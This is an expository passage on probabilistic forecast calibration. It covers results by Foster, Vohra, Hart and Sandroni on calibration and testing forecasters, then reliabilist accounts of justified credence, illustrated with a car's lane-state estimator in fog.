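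Suppose past forecasts of 0.5 that a lane is clear were too low by a total of 3, and forecasts of 0.6 were too high by a total of 1. The forecaster now picks 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.6 with probability 3/4, so each total multiplied by the chance of using its forecast is 3/4. A clear lane makes the first total worse and the second better, and a blocked lane does the reverse. With these odds the two effects almost cancel, and the small remainder is the same whether the lane is clear or blocked. The totals therefore cannot grow quickly, whatever the sequence of outcomes, and a finer grid of possible forecasts can make the long-run error arbitrarily small.

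The rule uses no observations of the road except whether the lane was clear, which it receives after each forecast. Running one copy in fog and another in clear air would even produce forecasts calibrated in both conditions. Foster and Vohra describe a much stronger result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, in which a random scheme stays calibrated on every subsequence that a computer program could pick out from past outcomes, again without any knowledge of the process.

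So calibration alone is poor evidence that a forecaster understands what it forecasts. For a perception model, how much this matters depends on whether the model gets feedback. An estimator that keeps adjusting itself as it learns the true states could be well calibrated only because of those adjustments. A network frozen before testing gets no such feedback, so its calibration on fresh data does show something about how its outputs relate to the state in that population, though perhaps only that they match the base rate. The theorem also fails if the outcome can depend on the forecast drawn, as when a car brakes because of its latest forecast and other drivers react.

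### Can any test identify an expert?

Sandroni proved a general limit on tests of forecasts, which Foster and Vohra also report. If a test ends after a fixed number of periods, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass it with high probability, then some random forecasting method will pass it with the same probability on every sequence, without any knowledge of the process. The method has to use knowledge of the test or, if the tester will choose among several tests, the probability of each choice.

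Foster and Vohra discuss several ways to avoid this result by changing its assumptions. A tester can restrict in advance which kinds of process are possible. Passing without knowledge of the process may also take far more computing power than running the test. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that a forecaster without this knowledge can pass only by factoring large numbers, which most computer scientists believe is infeasible on ordinary computers. In practice, the most useful approach is to compare forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities and the other does not, a simple test can tell them apart to any desired precision in a fixed time.

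Foster and Hart conclude that one should look for expertise in the Brier score instead of the calibration score. The refinement part of the Brier score measures how well a forecaster sorts the cases, and the random rule does not improve it. Both forecasters in the fog example above are calibrated in the long run, but the one who distinguishes fog from clear air has a better Brier score, 0.064 compared with 0.090 for the other.

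Forecasts can be calibrated without losing the forecaster's expertise. Foster and Hart use "calibeating" to mean keeping another forecaster's sorting of cases while correcting their probabilities. The simplest method replaces each probability with the average outcome so far when the forecaster gave it. If an estimator gives a state a probability of 0.9 in clear air and 0.7 in fog, but the estimated state is correct 98% and 58% of the time, this method will soon give probabilities close to 0.98 and 0.58.

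*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) extends the analysis from the Brier score to all bounded proper scores. It shows that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual squared measure is also calibrated by every other bounded proper score. However, it also constructs two perfectly calibrated forecasters, the first of whom is at least as refined as the second by the Brier score but not by another proper score. The choice of score can therefore affect which of two calibrated estimators is considered more informative.

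They also show that acting on calibrated forecasts made without knowledge still brings "no regrets" in the long run, in a series of decisions with bounded payoffs. If the forecast is always 0.9 and the delivery robot knows nothing else, it is right to drive on, with an average loss of 0.5 per moment. With separate forecasts for clear air and fog, it would drive in clear air (80% of moments, average loss 0.1) and stop in fog (20% of moments, loss 1), which reduces the average loss to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

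### Reliabilism about degrees of belief

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A degree of belief of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so reliabilists need another measure of success, and calibration is an obvious candidate. Dunn developed this idea in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015). In his account, a process is reliable if the degrees of belief it produces match how often the corresponding claims are true, so that about 70 percent of the claims it rates at 0.7 are true.

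*Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (Tang, 2016) argues that a degree of belief is justified if it rests on some ground, such as a visual experience, and is close to the objective probability of the claim given that ground. Justification then depends on the strength of the evidence in hand rather than on the track record of a process.

Pettigrew argued in *What Is Justified Credence?* (2021) that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, properly understood, classify the same degrees of belief as justified. He objected that neither explains why anyone should care about having such beliefs, since being calibrated is not in itself a way of being close to the truth. On his own account, a degree of belief is justified if its expected accuracy, given its ground, is high, with accuracy measured by a proper score. Given fog, a degree of belief x that the lane is clear has an expected Brier score of (x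 − 0.58)² + 0.24, which is lowest (most accurate) at x = 0.58. Pettigrew therefore counts the same degrees of belief as justified as Dunn and Tang do, but gives their expected accuracy as the reason to value them.

All three accounts face a form of the reference-class problem, which epistemologists call the generality problem. When the estimator outputs 0.9 in fog, it follows both the process "output 0.9 at every moment", which is calibrated, and the process "output 0.9 in fog", which is not. Dunn's account can't determine whether 0.9 is justified until someone decides which description counts. On Tang's and Pettigrew's accounts, the answer depends on the ground: 0.9 is justified if the ground consists only of what the estimator uses, which is the same in all weather, but not if it includes the foggy image from the camera.

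For engineering purposes, the second reading is more useful, because an estimate should not be judged good if it ignores the car's own sensor data. It also gives a workable way to choose the reference class, which is the set of moments that match the current one in every respect that the car can sense, that affects the state of the lane, and for which there is enough data to estimate a frequency. This rules out a probability of 0.9 in fog, but it does not give the single case one true probability, because the class changes when the car gets a better sensor.

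An older objection to reliabilism also applies to calibration. BonJour imagined a clairvoyant whose beliefs are reliably true but who has no reason to think so, and many philosophers find it odd to call those beliefs justified. A passenger who trusts a probability of 0.58 from a calibrated estimator without knowing anything about the estimator is in a similar position. An engineer who has compared the estimator's outputs in fog with the true states does have a reason to trust it.
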